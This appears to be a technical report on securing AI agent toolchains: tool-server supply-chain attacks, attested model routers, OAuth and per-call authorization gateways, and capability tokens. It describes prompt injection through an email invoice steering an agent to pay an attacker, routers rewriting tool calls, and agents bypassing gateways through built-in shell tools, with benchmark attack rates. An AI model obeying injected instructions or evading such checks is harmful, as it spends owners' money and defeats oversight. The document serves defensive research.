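The official MCP Registry checks less than npm does. It is still in preview and holds only descriptions that point to packages or servers elsewhere, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. Publishers must prove that they control the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, so the developer of postmark-mcp could not have listed it under Postmark's domain. For an npm package, the registry also checks that the package contains the matching server name, according to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*. The registry leaves security scanning to package registries and marketplaces.

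Some tool servers come as a single downloadable file, called a bundle. The publisher must list the bundle's digest, but Model Context Protocol leaves it to the client to compare the digest with the file. Remote servers get a weaker check because the user never receives a file. The registry confirms that the publisher controls the server's name but, according to Model Context Protocol, not the web address in the listing. None of these rules gives a client evidence of which code a remote server is running.

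### Signed tool descriptions

A signature on a package may not cover the tool descriptions that a tool server sends, because the server can generate them when it runs or fetch them from somewhere else. Microsoft closes this gap for tool servers that developers register with Windows. The developer must declare every tool in the bundle's manifest, the file that describes its contents, and the declared list must exactly match what the server returns at run time. A signature on the whole bundle then covers the tool list, and the developer must publish a new release to change the wording.

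Matching descriptions do not guarantee matching behaviour, though. The line of code that added a hidden recipient in postmark-mcp required no change to its email tool's description, so comparing lists would probably have missed it. Updates are another problem, because users may have approved only an earlier version. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, found that in all seven agent programs they tested, a plugin could gain new powers through an update without fresh approval.

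### Malicious packages with valid signatures

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a maker of open-source JavaScript libraries. This took about six minutes, according to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). The attackers got their own code to run inside TanStack's genuine build and published under its identity without forging any signatures, so every package carried valid provenance with the correct repository and workflow.

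Several reports said the packages had met SLSA's Build Level 3. The SLSA project disputes this because the build platform did not isolate builds from one another, and argues that a Level 3 platform would have blocked the attackers' route. A stricter provenance policy would not have helped, because the provenance record accurately described a build that the attackers had taken over. Both runs that published the malicious packages ended in failure, which was another warning sign, but standard tools for verifying provenance do not check whether a run succeeded.

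Level 3 also moves trust instead of removing it. On GitHub, a project reaches Level 3 by calling a shared workflow, so the project's users must trust whoever controls that workflow. Isolation only ensures that the package matches the source code, so a Level 3 platform will still build malware if the source is malicious.

In a second attack three weeks later, on 1 June, someone using a Red Hat maintainer's account published malicious versions of more than 30 npm packages. Boost Security Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) traces them to fake workflows on temporary branches (side copies of a project's code), which the attacker soon deleted. The protection on the project's main branch worked, but npm had checked only the repository and the workflow's filename, not the branch.

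The provenance recorded the temporary branch correctly, so a client that accepted only releases from the main branch would have rejected the packages. Boost Security Labs adds that PyPI's version of trusted publishing does not check the branch either. Boost published its analysis during the investigation and inferred the project's npm settings from the fact that the releases went through. It also concludes that this automated attack would have been stopped by staged publishing, which relies on a person approving the release as well as on the build's identity.

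Bloom Security found a flaw in npm's trusted publishing, which linked a package to its repository by the repository's name instead of its permanent ID number. Names can change hands on GitHub, so whoever took over an abandoned name could inherit the trust attached to it. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that the exposed packages had more than 10 million downloads in total, though this figure does not measure actual attacks.

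GitHub fixed the npm flaw on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it. The company had known about the general weakness since at least April, when GitHub (2026) announced permanent numbers to address it in the identity tokens that workflows present to cloud services such as AWS. GitHub also scheduled a default block on the workflow trigger involved in the TanStack attack, starting on 2 December for public repositories.

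### Pinned servers that kept changing

A user can pin a tool server, which means configuring the agent to run one exact version, but the server's dependencies, the other packages it needs to work, can still change. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes tests by the security company Corelight in which one pinned server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software kit.

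The launcher used the pinned version of the server but did not use the project's lock file, which lists the exact digest of every dependency. When it rebuilt the server's environment, it downloaded whatever dependency versions the registry provided. A valid signature on the server's own package would therefore have covered only part of the code that ran. The consequences could be serious, because the servers on that workstation had access to the firewall and ten other management systems, and connected to them over 1,600 times in one week.

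Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. The recommended setup for 23 of them would fetch dependencies from a public registry when the server is installed, built into an image or launched. The 35 are not a random sample, so the share may differ among other servers.

Corelight froze the dependencies of five servers by installing the servers from lock files and launching them directly. Over the next two weeks, the servers started 457 times and their packages never changed. But frozen code also misses security fixes. When the team froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day.

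### How AEGIS checks a running router

Code signing cannot help much with model routers and remote tool servers, because they run on machines the user does not control, and their operators can replace the software at any time. Remote attestation relies on hardware that can run a program in an enclave, an isolated part of the machine that even the operator's operating system cannot read or change. The platform computes a digest, called a measurement, of the exact software image it loads, and signs a statement containing it. A measurement of the whole image would change if any dependency inside it changed, so it would expose the drift that Corelight found.

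Xie and colleagues' AEGIS system applies remote attestation to a model router. The client's encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, which also contains the code that relays requests and replies and a fixed list of destinations. Customer accounts, billing and the choice of provider account stay on the operator's ordinary machine. The operator's software can select a destination from the list by name, but none of the fields it exchanges with the enclave can carry a network address or any part of the conversation.

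The client checks the router before it sends any data:

1. The operator publishes the source code and the expected measurement in a signed file, and records the file in a transparency log.
2. The user, or a coding agent working for the user, reviews the code and rebuilds it. If the rebuilt program has the published measurement m\*, the client stores m\* for later checks.
3. At the start of a session, the client sends a new random number n. The enclave returns a statement signed by the hardware platform, which contains the measurement, n and the digest of the certificate that protects the connection.
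4. A small program on the user's machine verifies the signature and confirms that all three values match. It also checks that nobody has started the enclave in debugging mode. Only then does it release the request.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old statement. The certificate's digest prevents the operator from showing the client a genuine statement from one enclave while connecting the client to another program. Some earlier gateways let the client check the attestation only after sending the request, by which time a dishonest operator could have read it.

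Xie and colleagues also give a mathematical bound on tampering. Let b be the request the client sends and r the provider's reply, and let b′ and r′ be the versions that the other side accepts. Then

Pr[b′ ≠ b or r′ ≠ r] ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

ε₁ is the probability that an attacker makes the enclave run its program incorrectly, and ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities of breaking the encrypted connections to the client and to the provider. If the hardware and encryption work as intended, all three are negligible. The bound also assumes that the program passes on every byte unchanged. The operator can still make requests fail, but cannot pass off an altered reply as a successful one.

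In the tests, all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues described succeeded against an ordinary router, and AEGIS blocked them all. The researchers tested whether the operator's software had any means of carrying out each attack, so the result is not a detection rate like an anomaly filter's.

The protection adds little delay to ordinary requests. AEGIS adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with 3.7 milliseconds for the same relay code outside an enclave, while a call to a model takes about a second. The delay grows with request size, to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for four megabytes.

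Attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is harmless, so the argument depends on someone reading the code. Xie and colleagues therefore kept the trusted relay to 851 lines. By a broader count, it has 1,236 lines, against 10,434 for the most similar open-source gateway. The researchers planted ten security faults and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. Review by a coding agent is therefore practical for a program this small, but one clean result would not rule out a deliberate fault. The 851 lines also exclude the shared toolkit and base image beneath the relay, which need their own audit.

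### What AEGIS leaves out

AEGIS assumes that the model and its provider are honest, and it does not cover physical attacks on the enclave or attacks that exploit side effects of how a processor works. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that published attacks have broken enclave hardware. *Foreshadow* (2018), which they cite, extracted keys from Intel's SGX enclaves by exploiting instructions that the processor runs ahead of time. Anyone who obtained a key for signing attestation statements could falsely attest that a particular program was running.

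The AEGIS prototype uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so the SGX result does not directly apply to it. Its users still have to trust Amazon, which makes the platform and runs the data centres. Physical attacks would be a more serious concern if the router operator owned the hardware, because an operator who rents a machine from Amazon has no physical access to it.

Encryption also leaves the size and timing of messages visible. Models send their replies in small pieces, and earlier research has reconstructed text from the sizes of those pieces. A router's operator is unusually well placed to do this, because all the traffic passes through their machine and they can generate messages with known text to learn from. AEGIS does not pad messages or disguise their timing.

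### Replies signed by the model's provider

Liu and colleagues' alternative, a signature from the model's provider on each reply, needs no enclave. It would also work through a long chain of resellers, because none of them could alter the reply without invalidating the signature. AEGIS has so far covered only one router at a time. In tests with three services, it carried all 100 requests to each, but one service was OpenRouter, a router that reads the traffic it receives. AEGIS treats OpenRouter as an honest provider.

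The provider would have to adopt the signatures, whereas AEGIS works with existing interfaces. The router could also change the user's question and return the provider's correctly signed answer to the changed version, unless the signature covered the request as well.

Coding agents may also act on the first part of a reply before the rest arrives, and a signature computed over the complete reply would come too late to prevent that. In AEGIS, the encrypted connection protects each piece as it arrives.

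### Which incidents a check would have stopped

The incidents described so far show that the protection a signature provides depends heavily on what the client compares it with. The table applies only to clients that refuse to proceed when a check fails, and most clients today proceed anyway.

| Kind of incident | Signature check at installation | Attestation of the running program |
|---|---|---|
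| Copy of a known product (postmark-mcp, the Oura server) | Stops it if the client requires the real maker's identity | Stops it only if the client requires the real maker's program |
| New malicious tool with no original (the fake exchange tools) | No, the attacker can sign it | No, unless someone reviews the code first |
| Stolen publishing token (LiteLLM, in Crosley's account) | Stops it if the client requires provenance from the project's own build | Stops it if the client accepts only an earlier, reviewed version |
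| Hijacked build (TanStack) | No, the signatures were valid | Stops it if the client accepts only an earlier, reviewed version |
| Hijacked host (the flaw at Smithery) | No, the published package is unchanged | Stops it if the server runs in an enclave |
| Router that rewrites tool calls (9 of the 428) | No, the user never installs the router | Yes |
| Bug in honest software (LiteLLM's leak of provider keys) | No | No, the right program is running |
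| Prompt injection (the invoice inbox) | No | No, the right program is running |

Signature checks are most useful against copies, because an impostor cannot produce provenance from someone else's repository. But the user has to know which repository is the right one. Someone who finds a tool server through a search may not know who really makes it, and a fake validly signed by its own author would look normal.

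Attestation covers more of the table, but in most cases only if someone has reviewed the exact version in use. Such a review is realistic for a relay of 851 lines but much harder for a tool server with 69 frequently updated packages. Attestation also does not protect a user whose own machine is compromised, as in the Apex Accelerator case, because malware on that machine could disable the program that performs the check.

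### What the bank still cannot tell

AEGIS gives its evidence to the client, and the service at the other end receives an ordinary request. A bank receiving that request would learn nothing about the relays. To rely on them, it would need evidence about every program on the path, including the client application on the owner's phone. Xie and colleagues leave even a chain of attested routers to future work.

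Some relays also cannot meet the condition that every fᵢ leaves the message unchanged. A model router can pass on exactly the bytes it receives, but an orchestrator has to turn a sentence and an invoice into a new payment instruction, and a tool server has to translate that instruction into the bank's format. Xie and colleagues note that when attested code reshapes a message, attestation proves only that the code ran, not that the new message means what the person intended.

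Even if every relay ran reviewed code in an enclave, the hidden request in the inbox example could still lead to a payment. Each relay would handle the request as its code prescribed, and the bank would receive an instruction that was unaltered in transit but never authorized by the company's owner. Provenance and attestation identify the code that handled a request, but they don't record what the owner agreed to.

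## The case for a trusted authorization service that decides each call

Designers of identity providers and gateways assume that the agent and its orchestrator may be compromised, so they give the decision on each call to a separate service that the agent cannot change, rather than verifying those programs. An identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, is the service a company's staff use to sign in. A gateway is a program between the agent and its tools that allows or refuses each call. In the invoice example, the orchestrator could propose any payment, but only the trusted service could issue a permission that the next system accepts.

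The underlying principle is complete mediation, which means checking every attempt to use a resource as it happens instead of relying on a broad permission granted at the start. Surapani and colleagues apply this principle to agents by requiring an authorization decision at each tool call.

Identity providers also argue for managing access in one place. According to Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, employees already sign in through one service, and the security team wants to decide there who may reach what. In an MCP extension for this, the identity provider signs a short-lived statement that a certain user may reach a certain tool server through a certain client. The client trades the statement for an access token without opening a browser. Employees then no longer have to authorize each tool server themselves, according to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*.

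Gateway designers want to take this work out of the agents. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project, sees clients such as Claude, Cursor and VS Code adopting the extension, but considers it expensive and fragile to build into every in-house agent. For the invoice, though, the signed statement identifies only the user, the client and the tool server, not the supplier or the 4,200 euros. The security team's policy also replaces the owner's on-screen approval.

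### How OAuth handles the payment

Most of these services build on OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without knowing the password. An authorization server asks the person for permission and issues an access token to the program. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the invoice payment would go as follows:

1. The client asks the tool server to pay, without a token. The tool server refuses and replies with the location of the authorization server it trusts.
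2. The client opens the owner's browser at the authorization server. It sends the permissions it wants, called scopes, along with the address of the tool server and the digest of a new random secret.
3. The owner signs in and approves. The authorization server returns a one-time code through the browser.
4. The client sends the code and the secret to the authorization server, which checks the secret against the digest and issues an access token. A thief who intercepted only the code could not redeem it.
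5. The client repeats the payment request with the token. The tool server checks that the token is valid, has not expired and was meant for this server.

The client is part of the application that contains the agent, so the agent's own software holds the token. The owner has approved a scope, such as making payments, that doesn't have to specify a supplier or an amount. The approval may also be older than the invoice, because many clients receive a refresh token that lets them get new access tokens without asking the owner again.

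MCP forbids the tool server from passing on the token it receives, so the server acts as a client to the bank and uses a separate token from the bank's authorization server (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization Security Considerations*, 2026).

### Four additions to OAuth

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another. The tool server could use this to get a token that covers only what the bank needs. The new token can allow impersonation, which makes the tool server look exactly like the owner, or delegation, which names both the owner and the program acting for the owner, so the bank can see that it is dealing with an agent.

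The exchange does not tie the new token closely to the old one, so the new token may still work after the owner cancels the old one. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) write that the standard also lacks common rules for checking a long chain of agents, and they propose such rules in their draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*.

Rich authorization requests, defined in RFC 9396, replace a broad scope with structured details, which for a payment can include the amount, currency and receiving account. The authorization server can show these details to the owner, and the bank can compare them with the instruction it receives. Of the four additions, this one comes closest to effect binding.

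Sender-constrained tokens protect against token theft. In DPoP, the version defined in RFC 9449, the client signs a short proof for every request with a private key tied to the token, so a stolen token is useless without the key (Practical DevSecOps, *What Are Sender-Constrained Tokens (DPoP) in MCP?*). The signature covers the web address and the type of request but not the body, so it would not reveal a changed account number there.

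Transaction tokens protect the details of a request as it moves between a company's own systems. In the draft *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, July 2026), the company's outer interface exchanges the incoming access token for a signed token containing fixed details of the call. In the draft's example, the call is an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares, and the token expires after six minutes. Every program in the chain receives the same token and can check its part of the work against it, so a payments program could notice that an earlier one had changed the amount.

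Each transaction token is valid only within one trust domain, a group of systems under common security controls, and each domain has a single issuing service. The supplier's payment leaves the company's domain when it reaches the bank. *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (O'Dell, 2026) proposes exchanging the transaction token for a grant that the other domain accepts.

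The issuing service also depends on the information it receives. A program inside the domain may start a transaction for a user and describe that user in an unsigned statement. Tulshibagwale and colleagues leave the issuing service to decide whether to authorize that program.

### What MCP requires

The July 2026 revision of MCP, which was still current in September according to WorkOS (2026), makes authorization optional. Tool servers that support authorization over the web should follow the OAuth process above, while those that run on the user's own machine should read their credentials from the environment, meaning settings stored on that machine.

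When a tool server supports authorization, the main rules are that the client must name that server when it requests a token, and that the server must reject tokens not issued for it. WorkOS, which sells login services, considers both rules widely neglected. The client must also send the token as a bearer token with every request. Short token lifetimes are recommended but not required.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision added protection against a malicious authorization server. If a reply names the server that issued it, the client must check that name before redeeming the authorization code. The client also must not reuse its credentials with a different authorization server.

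Two other rules matter for payments. If a call needs a permission the token lacks, the client should request a new token with the old scopes plus the missing one, so an agent's authority can grow during a task. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client must resend the request under a new request number, which means the tool server cannot use request numbers to recognise a repeated payment.

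### What a compromised orchestrator can do with a valid token

The client has already let the orchestrator use a valid token, so a compromised orchestrator does not need to steal one. How much harm it can do depends on how specific the token is.

| Token | What the receiving system can check | What the orchestrator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token with a payment scope | The token is valid and meant for this system | Change the payee or amount, or make extra payments |
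| Exchanged token that names the agent | Which program is acting for which person | The same, within the scope of the new token |
| Sender-constrained token | The request comes from the holder of the key | The same, because its own software holds the key |
| Transaction token | The details match those fixed when the service issued the token | Supply a false account number before that point |
| Token with rich authorization details | The payment matches the amount and account in the token | Ask the owner to approve the wrong payment, or submit an approved one twice if the bank does not record its use |

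A short lifetime limits how long the orchestrator can misuse the token, but a single false payment takes only one request.

### AgentCap's permission for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) requires a separate authorization decision for every tool call. A program called the wrapper receives each call the model proposes and passes it to a policy engine. If the engine approves the call, it signs a short-lived token. A gateway checks the token and only then forwards the call to the tool server.

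The token has thirteen fields. Three identify the token, the agent and the session. Three describe the permission: the action, the resource and the declared intent, such as paying a bill. Three set limits: the time of issue, the expiry and the number of calls allowed. The other four record the agent's trust score, the permissions it must already hold, the permissions it may not combine with this one, and the matching entry in the audit log.

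The engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

1. It has not sandboxed the agent, which means cutting off its access after suspicious behaviour.
2. The requested permission is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Protected arguments, such as a payee, come from an acceptable source.
4. The policy allows the declared intent for this permission.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds every prerequisite permission in the same session.
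7. The new permission would not create a forbidden combination.

The declared intent is weak evidence because the model supplies it. Checking where arguments came from protects better against prompt injection. The policy marks the user's request and some data fields as trusted, and free text such as emails and documents as untrusted. AgentCap records where each value came from and refuses a call if a protected argument appears only in untrusted text.

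This would stop the payment in the inbox example, because the attacker's account number appears only in an email. It would also stop the genuine payment if the supplier's account number appeared only on the invoice. To avoid that, the company would also need to keep the number in a trusted place, such as its own list of suppliers.

Suresh and Gao's sample banking rule protects the recipient but not the amount, so an injected instruction to overpay the right supplier could pass the check. The token has no field for the recipient or the amount, and the gateway checks only the action and the resource against the request. AgentCap relies on the wrapper not to change the arguments after the engine has approved them.

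The trust score can also block legitimate work. It starts at 0.8, and every refusal or suspicious outcome multiplies it by 0.7. Every normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The sample rule requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments, so one mistaken refusal would lower the starting score to 0.56 and bar the agent from making payments until it had completed 79 normal calls. Two further refusals would sandbox the agent.

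### AgentCap's results on two benchmarks

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, and on 1,054 from InjecAgent, a similar benchmark. They used two OpenAI models and ran each condition once.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
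|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Each check takes less than 0.2 milliseconds.

Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because they only had to make the agent write a certain text, which no check on tool calls can prevent. Others changed an argument that the policy did not protect, and the rest passed a protected value through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted.

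The zeros for GPT-5.4 are strong results, but they depend on the policies. Suresh and Gao wrote the AgentDojo policies from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's own task descriptions, and froze them before the test. A company cannot see its employees' requests in advance, so its policy would probably either miss more attacks or block more legitimate work. Both benchmarks also date from 2024, so their attacks could not have been designed to get around AgentCap.

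### Tying each message to a human sender

AgentCap treats the user's request as trusted but does not verify cryptographically that the user sent it. *AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026), released in July, describes aiAuthZ, a gateway that adds this check. The gateway uses an HMAC, a fingerprint computed from a message and a secret key that the user and the gateway both hold.

For every message, the user's software computes an HMAC over the user's identity, the session, a digest of the text, a random number and the time. The gateway checks the HMAC and rejects any message that falls outside a five-minute window or reuses a random number. It then makes that message the active one for the session. Every tool call must include the active message's identifier, and the gateway checks the call against the role and limits of the person who sent the message.

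This defeats a common trick in which another person in a shared channel claims to speak for the owner. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios. Without the gateway, the fully tested models refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, but no attack reached a tool when the gateway was in place. Kodathala acknowledges that this result follows from the set-up, because the test registered every caller as a non-owner and the policy allowed only owners to use the tools.

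A comparison on nine cases from an earlier study of agent failures is more informative about the effect of checking identity. The full gateway blocked all nine, while a version that checked only arguments blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the owner needs, so a policy that ignores identity must either allow both of them to use it or block both. Kodathala wrote the arguments-only version for the comparison and did not test a competing product.

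Verifying identity does not solve the invoice problem, however, because a compromised orchestrator can quote the owner's genuine request to pay the supplier while proposing a different payment. The gateway never compares the payment with the request. Kodathala notes that only the user's argument rules and rate limits constrain an attack that runs under the user's own authority.

In banking tests on AgentDojo, the gateway used a list of known payees, not the identity check, to block seven calls that served the attacker. The two models had resisted every attack without the gateway, so it had little to improve. The list also blocked a genuine first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%.

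### What happens if calls go around the gateway

A gateway protects only the calls that pass through it. Kodathala connected two agent programs to an external gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model performed the sensitive action with those tools, bypassing the gateway. Suresh and Gao exclude this problem from AgentCap by assuming that an attacker cannot bypass its tool interface.

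aiAuthZ offers three remedies. A checking program warns about overlapping tools, and a locked-down network leaves the gateway as the agent's only way out. The strongest remedy is to keep all credentials on the gateway, which adds them to a call only after approving it. An agent that went around the gateway would then have nothing to show the bank. MCP's advice that local tool servers read credentials from the environment works against this, because it can leave a usable key on the agent's machine.

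Even if nobody can bypass the gateway, everyone must trust it. Whoever holds AgentCap's signing key can issue any permission. aiAuthZ's gateway holds every user's secret key, so it could forge a message from the owner. A bank that does not trust the gateway's operator therefore cannot rely on the gateway's records. Kodathala suggests signatures with a private key for such cases.

Mistakes in the policy are a more ordinary risk. AgentCap includes a program that looks for contradictory rules, and in a customer-service policy it found a permission that no agent could obtain. But the program cannot tell when the policy's author has trusted the wrong source. AgentCap also cannot detect a compromised client that replaces the owner's request before it arrives. A false account number in the replacement would be part of the trusted text, so it would pass the check on its origin.

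### Proofs that a request satisfied the policy

Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need to take a gateway's word. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, propose that an agent attach such a proof to each request. The public statement is

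x = (id, h_q, h_c, pid, n, t)

where id stands for the agent, h_q is a digest of the request and h_c a digest of its circumstances. The policy's version is pid, n is a number for single use and t is the time. The proof shows that the agent knows private data that match these values and satisfy the policy.

The checker accepts the request only if the proof is valid and n and t are fresh. Someone who intercepts the proof cannot use it for a different payment, because h_q would change. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández argue that a compromised gateway could accept old proofs again but could not make a proof for one request valid for another. This protects the bank only if the bank verifies the proof itself, because a compromised gateway could approve a payment without any proof.

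Their prototype covers part of this design. It ties a proof to an agent and to the digest of a whole plan, and shows that private attributes satisfy a fixed policy. It does not include the policy's version or the circumstances of the request. In 20 runs, creating a proof took 352 milliseconds on average and checking it took 309, both including program startup. No outside expert has audited the prototype, and users would have to trust a one-time setup procedure.

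The published conditions also don't require anyone to certify the private attributes, so an agent could satisfy the policy by making them up. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández concede that a valid proof does not show that the system then executed the request it describes. Showing that would require separate evidence from the moment of execution, such as remote attestation. The proof also contains nothing signed by the company's owner, so it could be valid for a payment that the policy permits but nobody requested.

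## The case for capability tokens that relays can only narrow

A capability token puts the permission in the request itself. The owner gives the orchestrator a token that allows a payment to the supplier, and the token travels with the instruction to the bank. Each relay can add restrictions before passing the token on but can't remove any. The bank checks the whole chain of restrictions, so it doesn't have to trust the relays or ask a separate service to decide on each call.

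The holder of a capability token can narrow it alone and offline, which suits agents because they often hand work to one another at short notice. Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP* that under OAuth only the authorization server can narrow a token. An orchestrator must therefore go back to the server to give a sub-agent less authority than its own.

Capability tokens also address the confused deputy problem, because a tool server can use the permission that came with a request instead of its own standing access. If the orchestrator in the inbox example had held only a read-only token, the finance sub-agent would have had no permission to make the payment. This works only if the payment tool has no other way to access the account.

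### How macaroons chain their restrictions

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a simple way to build such a token. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and one tag computed with HMAC, the keyed fingerprint that aiAuthZ also uses. The service that will carry out the request creates the macaroon with a secret root key.

In the invoice example, the bank would choose a root key k and an identifier id, and give the owner's software a macaroon for the company's account. The owner's software then adds three restrictions. It uses the previous tag as the key for each new one:

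| Restriction added | New tag |
|---|---|
| None (the bank's original macaroon) | t₀ = HMAC(k, id) |
| The payee is the supplier's account | t₁ = HMAC(t₀, payee restriction) |
| The amount is at most 4,200 euros | t₂ = HMAC(t₁, amount restriction) |
| The time is before 18:00 today | t₃ = HMAC(t₂, expiry restriction) |

The orchestrator receives the identifier, the three restrictions and t₃, but none of the earlier tags. When a payment arrives, the bank recomputes the chain from k, compares the result with t₃ and checks that the payment meets every restriction.

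If the orchestrator removed the expiry time, the bank would expect the tag t₂, which the orchestrator has never received and cannot work out from t₃ because HMAC cannot feasibly be reversed. To remove the amount limit but keep the expiry time, it would need HMAC(t₁, expiry restriction), and it does not have t₁ either. If it changes the supplier's account number in the list, the bank's calculation no longer produces t₃.

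A relay can add a restriction by using t₃ as the next key, but it gains nothing by adding a looser one. If it adds a limit of 10,000 euros, the payment must satisfy both limits, so the maximum remains 4,200 euros. The bank must also refuse any macaroon containing a restriction it cannot confirm.

A restriction can require evidence from another service. In an example by Birgisson and colleagues, a forum shares a stored file with Bob on condition that an authentication service confirms he is logged in. That service issues a second macaroon, which may last only seconds. Bob's software ties it to the first, so that a dishonest recipient cannot reuse the confirmation elsewhere, and then sends both to the storage service.

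*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) studies the construction formally. According to Birgisson and colleagues, its proofs cover three versions of the construction and show that the encryption used for outside confirmations must also detect tampering. The proofs concern the chain of tags and do not establish that anyone chose the right restrictions. For instance, if a read-only storage service later adds a delete command, old macaroons that never mentioned commands could permit deletion. Birgisson and colleagues advise the service to refuse the new command unless a macaroon explicitly allows it.

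### Checking a token without being able to forge one

The bank needs the root key to check a macaroon, and anyone with that key can compute a valid tag for any set of restrictions. If the bank shared the key with the tool server so that the server could reject bad payments early, the server could also create its own macaroons. A macaroon also doesn't prove to an outsider that the owner set the limits, because the bank could have produced the same tag.

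Birgisson and colleagues accepted this weakness for speed. On their test server, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while an RSA signature took 458 microseconds and generating an RSA key pair took 54,000. They wrote that macaroons' only real advantages over older public-key systems were efficiency and ease of adoption. Madden (2024) also objects that macaroons have no standard.

Biscuit replaces the macaroon's HMAC chain with a chain of digital signatures. One of Biscuit's designers said on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that they made the change because macaroons rely on a shared secret. The project is still active, and the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts it, lists a progress review in July 2026.

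The specification, *Biscuit, a bearer token with offline attenuation and decentralized verification*, divides a token into blocks. The first block contains the rights and each later block adds restrictions. If we leave out a label for the signature algorithm, the process is as follows:

1. The issuer, who holds the root private key sk₀, generates a new key pair (pk₁, sk₁). The issuer signs the first block together with pk₁ and puts sk₁ in the token.
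2. A relay that wants to narrow the token generates another pair (pk₂, sk₂). It uses sk₁ to sign its restrictions together with pk₂, then replaces sk₁ with sk₂ in the token.
3. The bank checks the first signature with the root public key pk₀, and each later signature with the public key in the block before it. It also checks that the private key in the token matches the last public key.

The next relay can add a block with sk₂, but it cannot remove the previous block, because that would require sk₁. The bank needs only pk₀ to verify the token, and pk₀ cannot be used to create tokens. The owner can therefore issue the token, whereas the bank has to issue a macaroon.

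If a relay adds a right instead of a restriction, the bank ignores it by default. The bank's rules accept rights only from the first block, unless the bank has chosen to trust an outside signer. A relay can also seal a token by replacing the private key with a final signature. Nobody can then add more blocks, but anyone who holds the token can still use it.

### Narrowing as a relation

Both designs make restrictions permanent. The bank also needs a rule for deciding whether one permission is narrower than another. Let p = (a, r, b, e, d) be a permission, where a is the action, r the resource, b the budget, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed. Then p′ is a valid narrowing of p if

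a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d

If a permission covers several actions or resources, the narrower one may leave some out but may not add any. For the invoice, the chain could be:

| Holder | Action and resource | Budget | Expiry | Delegations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Pay the supplier's account | €4,200 | 18:00 | 2 |
| Payments sub-agent | Pay the supplier's account | €4,200 | 17:30 | 1 |
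| Tool server | Pay the supplier's account | €4,200 | 17:00 | 0 |

If every step validly narrows the permission, the last permission must lie within the first, however many relays there are. Amounts and times are simple to compare. For actions and resources, what counts as narrower depends on the field, as Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) note in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*. A subfolder clearly lies inside its parent folder, but a bank would have to decide for itself whether permission to schedule a payment is narrower than permission to make one.

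The relation also compares each permission only with the one above it. An orchestrator with a budget of 4,200 euros could give two sub-agents valid tokens for 4,200 each, and they could spend 8,400 between them. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined use as one of the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. To close that gap here, the bank would have to add up the payments made under the original permission.

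### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), published in March 2026, applies these rules to agents that communicate through MCP, the similar Agent2Agent protocol or the ordinary web. Its longer token format uses Biscuit. The human or system that starts the task signs an authority block that lists the allowed tools, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum delegation depth, which is three by default.

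Each agent that delegates adds a block and signs it with its own key. The block names the agent and the recipient, narrows the permission and states why the agent is delegating. The agent that does the work may add a completion block that records what the work cost and a digest of the result, but this is only the agent's own account unless someone else checks and signs it.

AIP treats a budget as a limit on one token, not as a running total. The receiving service does not add up spending. Prakash leaves that to the orchestrator, the software that runs the agents, but the bank is trying not to trust the orchestrator because it may be compromised.

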